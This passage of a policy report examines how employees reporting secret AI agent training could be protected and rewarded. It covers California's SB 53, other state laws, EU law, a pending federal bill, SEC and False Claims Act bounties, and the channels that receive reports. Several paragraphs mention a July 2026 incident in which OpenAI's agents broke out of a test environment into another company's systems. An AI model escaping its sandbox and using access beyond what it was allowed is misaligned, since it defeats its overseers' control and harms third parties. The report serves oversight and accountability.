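An engineer at an established company who reported a hidden agent project would depend on labour law for protection, and most whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal acts. The United States has no general whistleblower statute for private employees, only laws that protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Training an autonomous general agent is legal today, so a report of it usually falls outside these laws. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model would break out of its test environment and reach another company's systems, as happened in July 2026, and warned the government. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee.

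The earlier example of the builder of training environments is a useful test of each law. The builder writes accounting tasks for a declared coding assistant and comes to believe that the tasks are really for training a general agent.

### What staff promise not to say

A company's contracts can silence staff even before retaliation becomes an issue. A non-disclosure agreement forbids them to reveal confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even if everything they say is already public.

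OpenAI used the second kind on people who were leaving. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing employees had to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. After the coverage, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's vested equity and released former staff from the agreement. Former employees are valuable sources because the company can no longer fire them, but a threat to their equity can still deter them from speaking.

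In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that whistleblower laws did not help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked the companies to do four things:

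- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- refrain from punishing staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth request was the most demanding for the companies, because employees would decide for themselves when the other channels had failed. The signatories accepted that trade secrets should stay protected. American legislators have since acted on parts of the first two requests, but none of the American laws and bills discussed below protects an employee who goes to the press.

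### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, came into force on 1 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*). It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That threshold is a hundred times the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training. Once a company qualifies, the whistleblower rules also cover its smaller models, so they would cover a hidden agent project of any size at a leading laboratory. The law would not apply to a rogue group that had only ever trained small models.

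The protection is for employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that injures someone. Most engineers don't have that job, and the definition does not mention contractors or former employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. A legislative analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), dates the Assembly's amendments to 5 September 2025, eight days before the bill passed.

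A covered employee may report a breach of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The last two are the usual fears about autonomous agents, but an employee would need reasonable cause to expect harm on that scale.

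Reporting a breach may be easier. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that covers the risks of models they use internally. A safety employee who found that managers had kept an agent project out of the required risk assessments could probably report that without showing that the agent was dangerous.

Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or independent evaluators.

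An employee who claims retaliation under SB 53 must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then show, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. If a judge thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the company would have dismissed the employee anyway, the company would win under the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not". It would probably lose under SB 53, because lawyers generally take clear and convincing evidence to mean well over 60 per cent.

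If a company retaliates against a covered employee who reports, a court can order it to stop while the case continues. In deciding whether to do so, the court must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered staff. An appeal does not suspend the order. Employees who win can recover their legal fees.

SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making these reports, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The person who reports gets monthly updates. Directors see the reports every quarter, except any director accused in a report. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff their rights. However, the ban on restrictive contracts would not have helped Kokotajlo, who wanted to be free to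 warn the public.

SB 53 does not protect the builder, who designs training tasks and has no responsibility for safety incidents. They would have to rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of the law. SB 53 expressly lets employees it does not cover use that section to report breaches of SB 53. But training agents in secret is not illegal in itself, so the builder would have to connect it to some other breach, such as a failure to follow the company's published framework. Someone who writes accounting tasks is unlikely to know whether the company has assessed the project's risks.

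### Illinois, New York and the European Union

According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies California's narrow definition of a covered employee and its list of what they may report, and also lets them report to the state's emergency management agency. It omits California's rules on proof, court orders and legal fees. It also creates no private right of action, so employees cannot sue under it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but retaliation is not among the listed offences.

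Illinois's older Whistleblower Act would do far more for the builder. It bars employers from punishing employees for telling a government agency about a practice they believe in good faith is illegal or poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. Employees can sue under it even if they don't work in safety and have no reason to expect fifty casualties. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of illegal acts, but Illinois is another.

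Since 2022, New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, has protected employees who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also covers former employees and many independent contractors. Employees must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body. They can skip that step if they reasonably believe it would lead managers to destroy evidence, as might happen on a covert project.

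The builder would still have to describe a danger, not just say that the project is training an agent. When American courts apply similar wording to federal employees, they consider how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. A general fear of agents would probably fail that test. The builder would have a better case if they could say, for example, that the model had practised breaking into other companies' systems and that its sandbox had the same weakness as one from which an earlier model escaped.

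The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers many more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. The EU's AI Act extended it to reports of infringements of that act from August 2026. A whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true and may report it to the company, a national authority or an EU body. They may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger, and this right comes close to the fourth request in the "Right to Warn" letter. Once an employee shows that they reported and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted for another, justified reason.

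The AI Act does not ban general agents and mostly exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, so an employee who sees their company training one may have no infringement to report. They would have a better claim if the company was about to release the model with false documentation, because the EU's whistleblower directive also covers breaches that are very likely to occur.

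### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley with co-sponsors from both parties, would close more of these gaps than California's law does. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of any employer engaged in commerce, however little computing the employer uses. They could report any violation of federal law connected with AI, a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, or security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, says the person need only act in good faith, without proving that anyone broke the law. The bill's text is slightly stricter and requires a reasonable belief.

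Under the bill, employees could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to deal with the problem. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury if the department had not decided it within 180 days. The bill uses the burden of proof from an existing law for aviation workers, which works much like California's. Employees who won would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs. Employees could not sign these rights away, and companies could not force a dispute into private arbitration first.

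The builder would have a good chance of protection if they could describe the danger, and the data contractor from the same example would be covered on the same terms. The company might argue that its coding assistant falls under the bill's exemption for common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors and map software. That defence looks weak, because the builder would be reporting the training of the model itself.

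The bill is not law. AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* (2025) lists a House version introduced on the same day as Grassley's, 15 May 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a Senate procedure that a single objection can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and no later vote had been reported by the start of December. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes members of Congress pushing for new chip export provisions in the defence bill. If neither Grassley's bill nor the amendment passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the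 sponsors will have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses.

Another federal bill could weaken California's protections. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the House's FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. California employees would then have few breaches of SB 53 left to report. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that more protective state laws could stand. A Utah AI bill that would have given whistleblowers a right to sue died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable".

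### If agent training became illegal

A national law against training general agents would solve most of the builder's problem, because the builder could report a crime instead of having to describe a danger. The table assumes the builder is an employee who has a reasonable belief and reports to a national or state authority named in the law.

| Law | Protection today | Protection if agent training were illegal |
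|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No, wrong job | No, wrong job |
| California, section 1102.5 | Only if another law is broken | Yes |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Yes, if they can describe a danger | Yes |
| New York, section 740 | Yes, if they can describe a danger | Yes |
| EU directive | Only if the AI Act is infringed | Yes, if the ban were part of the AI Act |
| Federal bill | None until it passes | Yes, once passed |

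For a builder in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, the answer today is therefore probably no.

A treaty alone might not protect employees who report. If it bound only governments, a company that trained an agent would not be breaking American law until Congress passed a statute to implement the treaty. None of the American laws lists an international verification body as one that staff may report to, so an engineer who reported a clear violation directly to international inspectors could lose the protection they would have had if they had told the state attorney general. The agreement should therefore require each country to make the violation a domestic offence and to name the verification body as a lawful recipient of reports.

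### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had helped investigate the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Koch and his co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers, point out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI signed a White House accord that commits companies to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

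OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement that the Financial Express reproduced in full, it referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", but did not describe it. It said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it was still committed to bringing in external assessors.

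The researchers deny wrongdoing, and each gives a different account of what happened:

- **Korbak** was a point of contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and that OpenAI had allowed to examine records of the attack. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he was told that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details.
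- **Balesni** was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. The researchers' letter says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denies sharing intellectual property and calls the dismissal pretextual.
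- **Wang** says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, she says, and IT staff did not act on her request to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

The three also deny leaking information to the news site The Information about models whose reasoning is harder to monitor. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. The case also differs from standard whistleblowing. Korbak and Balesni say their outside contacts were part of their work, so the dispute is mainly about what the company had authorised them to share.

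### Proving retaliation when the report is confidential

An employee who reports a hidden project almost always reveals something confidential, which gives the employer a ready reason to dismiss them. SB 53 deals with the simplest case, where the alleged misconduct is the protected report itself, because the company can hardly call that report an independent reason for the dismissal.

Most cases would be less simple. A safety employee who told METR about a danger would have no protection under SB 53, because the law's list of protected recipients does not include nonprofit evaluators. If the employee had also told a manager, that report could be protected, but the company could say it dismissed them only for talking to METR. Copying files to support a report would give the company a separate reason for dismissal. Even an employee who copied nothing may have broken a rule in the past, such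 as by keeping access to a folder they should have given up, and the company can choose when to enforce that rule.

The company holds most of the evidence the employee would need to expose a pretext, including access logs, the investigation file and records of how it treated others who made the same mistake. A lawsuit can force the company to produce this evidence, but only after the employee has lost the job and found a lawyer. Arguing the case in public is also hard for the employee, because showing that the shared material was harmless could mean publishing it. OpenAI may face a similar difficulty if it cannot describe the alleged breach without revealing what it wants to protect. The strict standard of proof in SB 53 matters most here, since a company that offers only a vague account of a breach should lose. But that standard applies only after the employee shows that they made a protected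 report and that it contributed to the dismissal.

Since 2016, federal law has given employees immunity from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity would not cover a builder who reported a danger that was still legal. The federal AI bill protects only a "lawful act", so an employer could argue that taking documents was unlawful and therefore unprotected. The more generous EU directive excuses a breach of confidentiality if the reporter had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the infringement. It also excuses how they obtained the information, unless that was a crime in itself.

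The dismissals may also discourage people who have never thought of reporting anything. The three researchers write in their letter that former colleagues no longer know which contacts with outside experts are allowed. An agreement could reduce that uncertainty by listing in advance what staff may tell inspectors, such as the dates of their work, the kinds of tasks they built and the project's name. It should also forbid employers to treat anything on the list as confidential. The builder could then report from memory that they had written accounting tasks for a project registered as a coding assistant, without taking the configuration file that would prove the violation, which inspectors could demand.

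## Paying for reports

The laws in the previous section at best return employees to the position they were in before they reported. Some American programmes also pay people who report. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, gives people who expose securities fraud a share of the money it recovers. This programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, and Scher calls it a direct model for reports of forbidden AI research.

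### How the SEC's programme works

Anyone can send the SEC a tip. People who want to stay anonymous must have a lawyer submit it for them, but they don't have to give the SEC their name until it is about to pay them an award. If the tip leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC must pay between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects. The information has to come from the tipster's own knowledge or analysis, and the tipster must offer it before investigators ask for it.

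According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency presumes an award of the full 30 per cent if that would come to no more than $5 million and the whistleblower did not take part in the fraud, delay unreasonably or obstruct the company's internal reporting system. In other cases it mainly weighs how significant the information was and how much the person helped. Wasil and colleagues cite three whistleblowers who received $83 million between them after revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds. The bank settled for $415 million.

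In the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026, the SEC received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to The Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). A year earlier it had awarded $60 million to 48 people. The 2026 total was still far below the roughly $600 million awarded in 2023, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*. The number of tips is a poor measure of how many people report, because two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in 2025.

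Most people who report to the SEC receive nothing. It made 65 awards in 2026, one for every 400 tips that year, though many tips come from people without inside knowledge and awards usually concern tips from earlier years. Even after the SEC wins a case, it refuses most claims for an award. In 2025 it paid 48 claimants and refused 275, a success rate of about 15 per cent. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that it refused all 24 claims it decided in the next three months. One whistleblower in 2025 won an award for substantially advancing an investigation but received no money at the time, because the SEC had not collected any.

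### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue, in the government's name, anyone who has defrauded the government, such as a hospital that bills a public insurer for treatment it never gave. Lawyers call these qui tam suits. The whistleblower files the suit under seal, so the defendant does not learn of it while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over. A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss plus penalties. The whistleblower receives 15 to 25 per cent of the money recovered if the department takes over and 25 to 30 per cent if it does not.

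Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 False Claims Act suits in fiscal year 2025 (Justice Department, *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*). Whistleblower suits accounted for more than $5.3 billion of the year's $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments (Right Now Oregon, *False Claims Act Recoveries Hit Record $6.8 Billion in Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). The government has not collected all of the $6.8 billion, which includes a $1.6 billion verdict that the drug company Janssen is appealing (The Anti-Fraud Coalition, *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*).

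If the Justice Department declines to join a whistleblower's suit, the whistleblower can pursue it alone, which the SEC's programme does not allow. This could help an employee of an AI company that the government favoured and was reluctant to act against, but the department can also ask a court to dismiss the suit.

The act's future is uncertain. In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected the argument that whistleblowers who sue exercise the powers of federal officers without being properly appointed. The court sent two other constitutional objections back to the lower court (Morgan Lewis, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions*, 2026). Three sitting Supreme Court justices have expressed strong scepticism about these suits, according to Hockeimer, Legendy and colleagues (2026).

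### Whether money produces reports

Studies of actual reports suggest that cash awards encourage whistleblowing, though few of the federal employees surveyed in 2010 thought that one would sway them. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often applies because the government pays many of the bills, and 14 per cent in other industries.

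The comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that rewards work. Health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards, and its staff may find fraud easier to see. The study also covers only frauds that came to light, the same weakness that Hagen found in Grimes's conspiracy cases.

A later study, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021) by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, comes closer to isolating the effect of money. It uses appeals court rulings that changed the financial incentives for suits under the False Claims Act in only some parts of the country. Where the incentives became stronger, whistleblowers filed more suits. The Justice Department also took over a larger share of the suits, and more of them ended in settlements. We would expect the opposite if the extra money had mainly attracted weak claims.

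The evidence on the SEC's programme, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, is mostly about deterrence. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies strongly affected by the new rewards with companies whose staff could already earn rewards under state laws. They estimated that the programme cut the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22 per cent. Managers have a reason not to start a covert project if they know that any subordinate could get rich by reporting it, but a state that has already decided to cheat would probably respond by choosing its staff more carefully.

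Psychologists and economists have long suspected that payment can weaken moral motives, because someone who would report out of duty may not want to look like a bounty hunter. Experiments give this some support. In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel gave more than 2,000 American employees descriptions of misconduct and varied the legal incentive to report it. In some cases a monetary reward led to less reporting. This was most likely when the reward was small and people already thought the misconduct was seriously wrong.

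*Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), by Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo, reported a more favourable result from a laboratory game in which a firm could profit by breaking the law at the public's expense and its employees could report it. Rewards made employees considerably more likely to report and did little to weaken the motive of earning other people's approval. However, the participants had only a few dollars at stake and did not risk their careers.

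Many AI staff already think that lives are at stake, so offering them a token payment could be worse than offering nothing. A large payment would probably increase reporting, but it would not make up for a very low reporting rate. Biopreparat's rate was 1 in 3,000 a year. If payment tripled it, which is roughly the ratio between health care and other industries, a project with 30 informed insiders would still have only a 3 per cent chance of producing a report within a year, up from 1 per cent. With 300 insiders, the chance would rise from 10 to 26 per cent.

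### How large an award would have to be

An employee at a leading AI company may have far more to lose than the hospital clerks and accountants behind most of this evidence. Consider one with $2 million in equity, about what Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. If reporting carries a 50 per cent chance of losing that equity, the expected loss is $1 million. If the chance of an award is 20 per cent, the award must be *A* such that:

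0.2 × *A* = 0.5 × $2 million

This gives an *A* of $5 million, before counting any lost pay. If the employee also had a 50 per cent chance of losing $1 million in future pay, the award would have to be $7.5 million. The table shows how the break-even award for the equity alone changes with the two probabilities.

| Chance of losing the equity | Award needed at a 10% chance of receiving it | At 20% | At 50% |
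|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $5 million | $2.5 million | $1 million |
| 50% | $10 million | $5 million | $2 million |
| 75% | $15 million | $7.5 million | $3 million |

The assumed 20 per cent is slightly higher than the success rate of SEC claimants in 2025, and those claimants already knew that the SEC had won its case. Someone deciding whether to send a tip would have a lower chance of success unless their evidence was unusually good.

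Breaking even on average is also not enough for most people, because at these odds the employee has a 40 per cent chance of losing the equity and receiving no award. An employee with another $1 million in savings would need an award of about $25 million, five times the break-even figure. This assumes that the two risks are independent and that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to the employee, the latter being a common assumption in economics.

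A verification body could reduce that sum by making payment more certain. Doubling the chance of an award from 20 to 40 per cent halves the break-even amount. Promising to replace any equity lost because of a report removes most of the risk for the employee. In this example, replacement would cost the fund an average of $1 million per employee, the same as a 20 per cent chance of paying $5 million.

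However, the fund would have to replace the equity of people who were honestly mistaken, or the promise would not reassure anyone who was unsure. If 100 staff a year made mistaken reports and half of them lost $2 million each in equity, the fund would owe $100 million a year. Keeping reports confidential would reduce this cost, since an employer cannot punish someone for a report it never hears about. A law that stopped companies from taking back vested equity would reduce it further.

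### Where the money would come from

Both American programmes pay whistleblowers out of money collected from violators, and a breach of an AI agreement might not produce any. A state that ran a secret laboratory would be unlikely to pay a fine, and a rogue group might have nothing to take. Even a company's fine could be too small to fund a large award. At the SEC's maximum rate of 30 per cent, a government would have to collect nearly $17 million to pay a whistleblower $5 million. The maximum penalty for a first violation of Illinois's new AI law is $1 million, which would fund an award of only $300,000 at that rate.

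The False Claims Act is also limited to cases where someone has cheated the government out of money, so it does not cover a company that trains a forbidden agent at its own expense. A government that buys AI tools could partly close this gap by requiring suppliers to certify in their contracts that they comply with the agreement. A supplier that then secretly trained a forbidden agent could be making a false claim each time it sent a bill, and an engineer could sue for a share of up to three times the government's loss. This would cover large companies that sell to the US government, but not foreign laboratories or companies with no public contracts.

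AI chip smuggling fits the SEC's model better, because American export law already punishes it with fines. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would have the Commerce Department's export control bureau pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines it collected because of their information. Such a reward could attract reports from freight agents, resellers and data centre technicians, who can recognise an illegal shipment without knowing what the chips are for.

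But a reward set as a percentage of the fine is small for a small shipment. Under the main export control law, a civil fine can reach twice the value of the deal. For eight H100 chips, the fine would be at most about $500,000 and the reward at most $150,000.

Signatories would have to set up a fund in advance and pay awards whether or not anyone collected a fine. Leo Szilard planned to charge the accused government, but signatories would still need the fund because a government that denied the violation would be unlikely to pay. The cost would be modest for governments. The SEC pays awards from a reserve financed by violators, which held about $319 million at the end of fiscal year 2025, roughly twice what the SEC awarded in 2026. A fund of that size could pay a dozen awards of $25 million.

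A fund would also be steadier than a share of fines. The money the SEC ordered violators to pay fell to $1.095 billion in 2026, its lowest level in decades, as the agency brought fewer cases. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, sees signs that the SEC has become more sparing with awards, though it still strongly supports the whistleblower programme. But a signatory that disliked a report could withhold its next contribution to the fund, so governments should pay in several years' money at the start.

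### Objections to paying

Critics fear that payment would attract invented reports, and some paid informants have lied. The SEC limits the incentive to lie by paying only after it wins a case, and Wasil and colleagues propose paying only for verified information. Dey and her co-authors' results suggest that higher rewards need not lower the quality of claims.

False reports would still use up officials' time. The SEC can bar anyone who makes three frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in 2025, but this has not stopped two individuals from sending thousands of tips. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that whistleblower lawyers say AI is causing a surge of tips, although they think some may lead to "compelling" cases. False reports would be a greater problem for a body with only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country than for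 the SEC, which can reject a bad tip after reading it. Asking for details that only an insider could give, such as the project's registered name, would screen out many of the worst reports with little effort.

Paying a percentage of the fine also rewards delay. An employee who reports when the likely fine is $10 million could earn up to $3 million, but one who waits until it is $50 million could earn up to $15 million. The SEC cuts awards for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times in 2025. A verification body could avoid most of the problem by paying a fixed sum, or one that falls with each month after the employee learned of the violation. The reduction would have to be gradual, because staff often need time to gather proof.

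Paying more to whoever reports first would give staff another reason not to wait and would counter witnesses' tendency to leave reporting to each other. In the earlier volunteer's dilemma example with ten witnesses, a reward worth half the cost of reporting would raise the chance of a report from 54 to 79 per cent.

Governments may be the hardest to persuade. Paying a citizen millions to reveal a state project looks much like recruiting a spy, especially if a rival provides most of the money. A government could also use the payments to discredit genuine reports. Equal contributions from the leading powers would help, as would a treaty that made reporting lawful in every signatory country.

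Payments for reports about companies should cause less trouble. The SEC already pays foreigners who report securities fraud, and China was among its top five foreign sources of tips in 2025. A national authority could pay such awards from the common fund, so that an engineer in Shanghai or San Francisco would receive the money from their own government. Money would be of little use to staff of a secret state laboratory unless they had somewhere safe to live, so Scher suggests also offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

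## Building the channels that receive reports

An engineer who decides to report a hidden agent project also has to decide whom to tell. The choice determines who might learn the engineer's name, whether anyone can act on the report, and how long the violator has to hide the evidence. The table compares the main options, including two existing authorities and the verification body in the draft AI treaty.

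| Channel | Who could identify the reporter | Who can act | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Managers, if the details point to one person | The employer | At once, if it wants to |
| European AI Office | Three staff, if the reporter gives a name | The AI Office, on breaches of the AI Act | Feedback in three to six months |
| California attorney general | The office and any agency it refers the report to | The attorney general, if someone has broken a law | No fixed deadline |
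| International verification body (draft treaty) | Its intake staff, and others only if strictly necessary | Its Executive Council, by majority vote | Site access 24 hours after the call for an inspection, but no deadline before that |
| AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) | Its staff and a lawyer, unless the reporter stays anonymous | Nobody directly | Depends on the next channel |
| Press | The journalist | Nobody directly | Days to months |

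The employer owns the records and can stop the work, so it is a good place to report a project that a team has started without the directors' knowledge, but a bad place if the directors ordered it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to accept anonymous internal reports. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, employees may use the internal channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they also have reasonable cause for their belief. Someone who reports a sincere hunch could therefore follow the rules and still have no claim if the company identifies and punishes them.

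Staff can judge an internal channel better if the company publishes its policy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the whistleblowing systems of leading AI companies in summer 2025 and called on all of them to publish their policies, according to AIWI, which contributed to the research. OpenAI was the only company in the comparison that had published its full policy. A published policy lets a lawyer check who receives reports and whether the company promises not to try to identify people who report anonymously, but not whether the company keeps that promise.

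AIWI can't investigate a company, but it can help insiders choose where to go. It connects them with free lawyers, even if they stay anonymous, and provides technical advice from AI experts. That would suit the builder of training environments, who is unsure whether the accounting tasks amount to a violation.

A journalist can make a report public within days, but publication also warns the violator. Publicity works well against something a company can't hide, such as OpenAI's threat to take away departing employees' equity, which it dropped after press coverage. But a company could delete or move a secret training project before any official arrived. The press is more useful as a last resort, when an official channel has ignored a report.

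### The European and Californian channels

In November 2025, the European Commission opened an AI whistleblowing channel to the AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a developer can use it, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. They can also answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page.

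Officials can use the inbox to question a source they can't identify, which partly addresses Rotblat's objection that anonymous reports invite hoaxes. They could ask the builder what the project was called, when the work was done and what the manager said about testing.

Three staff receive all reports to the EU AI Office's whistleblowing channel, and they need the reporter's consent before giving identifying information to third parties, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI considers the protections promising but can't verify how they work in practice. It also advised on the channel's policies, so it isn't a neutral reviewer.

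The European Commission has a separate complaints tool that anyone can use if they identify themselves. Its *AI Act complaints tool* page excludes complaints about the main duties of general-purpose model developers. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a third route, for companies that build products on another developer's model. A neighbour who notices a suspicious building therefore has no anonymous way to tell the AI Office.

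The AI Office promises to acknowledge a whistleblower's report within seven working days and to decide within fourteen whether the matter falls within its powers. It then has three months, or six in exceptional cases, to report back on what it has done. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that uses these powers has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If it received the 500 mistaken reports a year imagined earlier, each member of staff would have about fourteen to handle on top of other work.

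The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Sending the same request to many companies could also protect a source. A question about accounting tasks would attract little notice if 30 companies received it, but a letter to one company would start a search for whoever had built those tasks.

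The AI Office invites reports of any activity that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust, even if the activity may not break the AI Act. But its powers are for enforcing the act, which doesn't ban general agents, so it might be unable to act on the builder's report. Engineers in the United States can also use the channel, but European law wouldn't protect them from retaliation. AIWI thinks some of them might qualify for the SEC's protection if their company had misled its shareholders, and advises them to see a lawyer first.

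California divides the work between two offices. One of them, the governor's Office of Emergency Services, runs a portal where developers and the public can report critical safety incidents, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Under SB 53, the office must review developers' reports but "may review" those from the public. A covert AI agent project that has injured nobody and hasn't deceived its developer would probably not count as a critical safety incident.

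The builder would do better to tell the attorney general, who runs a whistleblower hotline and refers calls to the appropriate authority. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and that the emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its conduct. Luskin finds that SB 53's list of recipients doesn't specify whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, or whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. An employee who reports to the wrong official might lose protection.

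SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, but the two offices may forward them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The list omits the risk of exposing the employee, which grows with every office that receives a copy. CalMatters (2025) notes that companies may have trade secrets removed from the incident reports that legislators see, so a copy could reveal little about the project and still identify the person who reported it.

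No usage figures for any of these AI channels appear to be public. California's should come first, since both offices must publish annual reports from 1 January 2027, according to ZwillGen. In November 2026, Scott Singer and colleagues wrote in *Trust but Verify* that the state still had to decide how to sort urgent reports from trivial ones.

### Making a report look like routine

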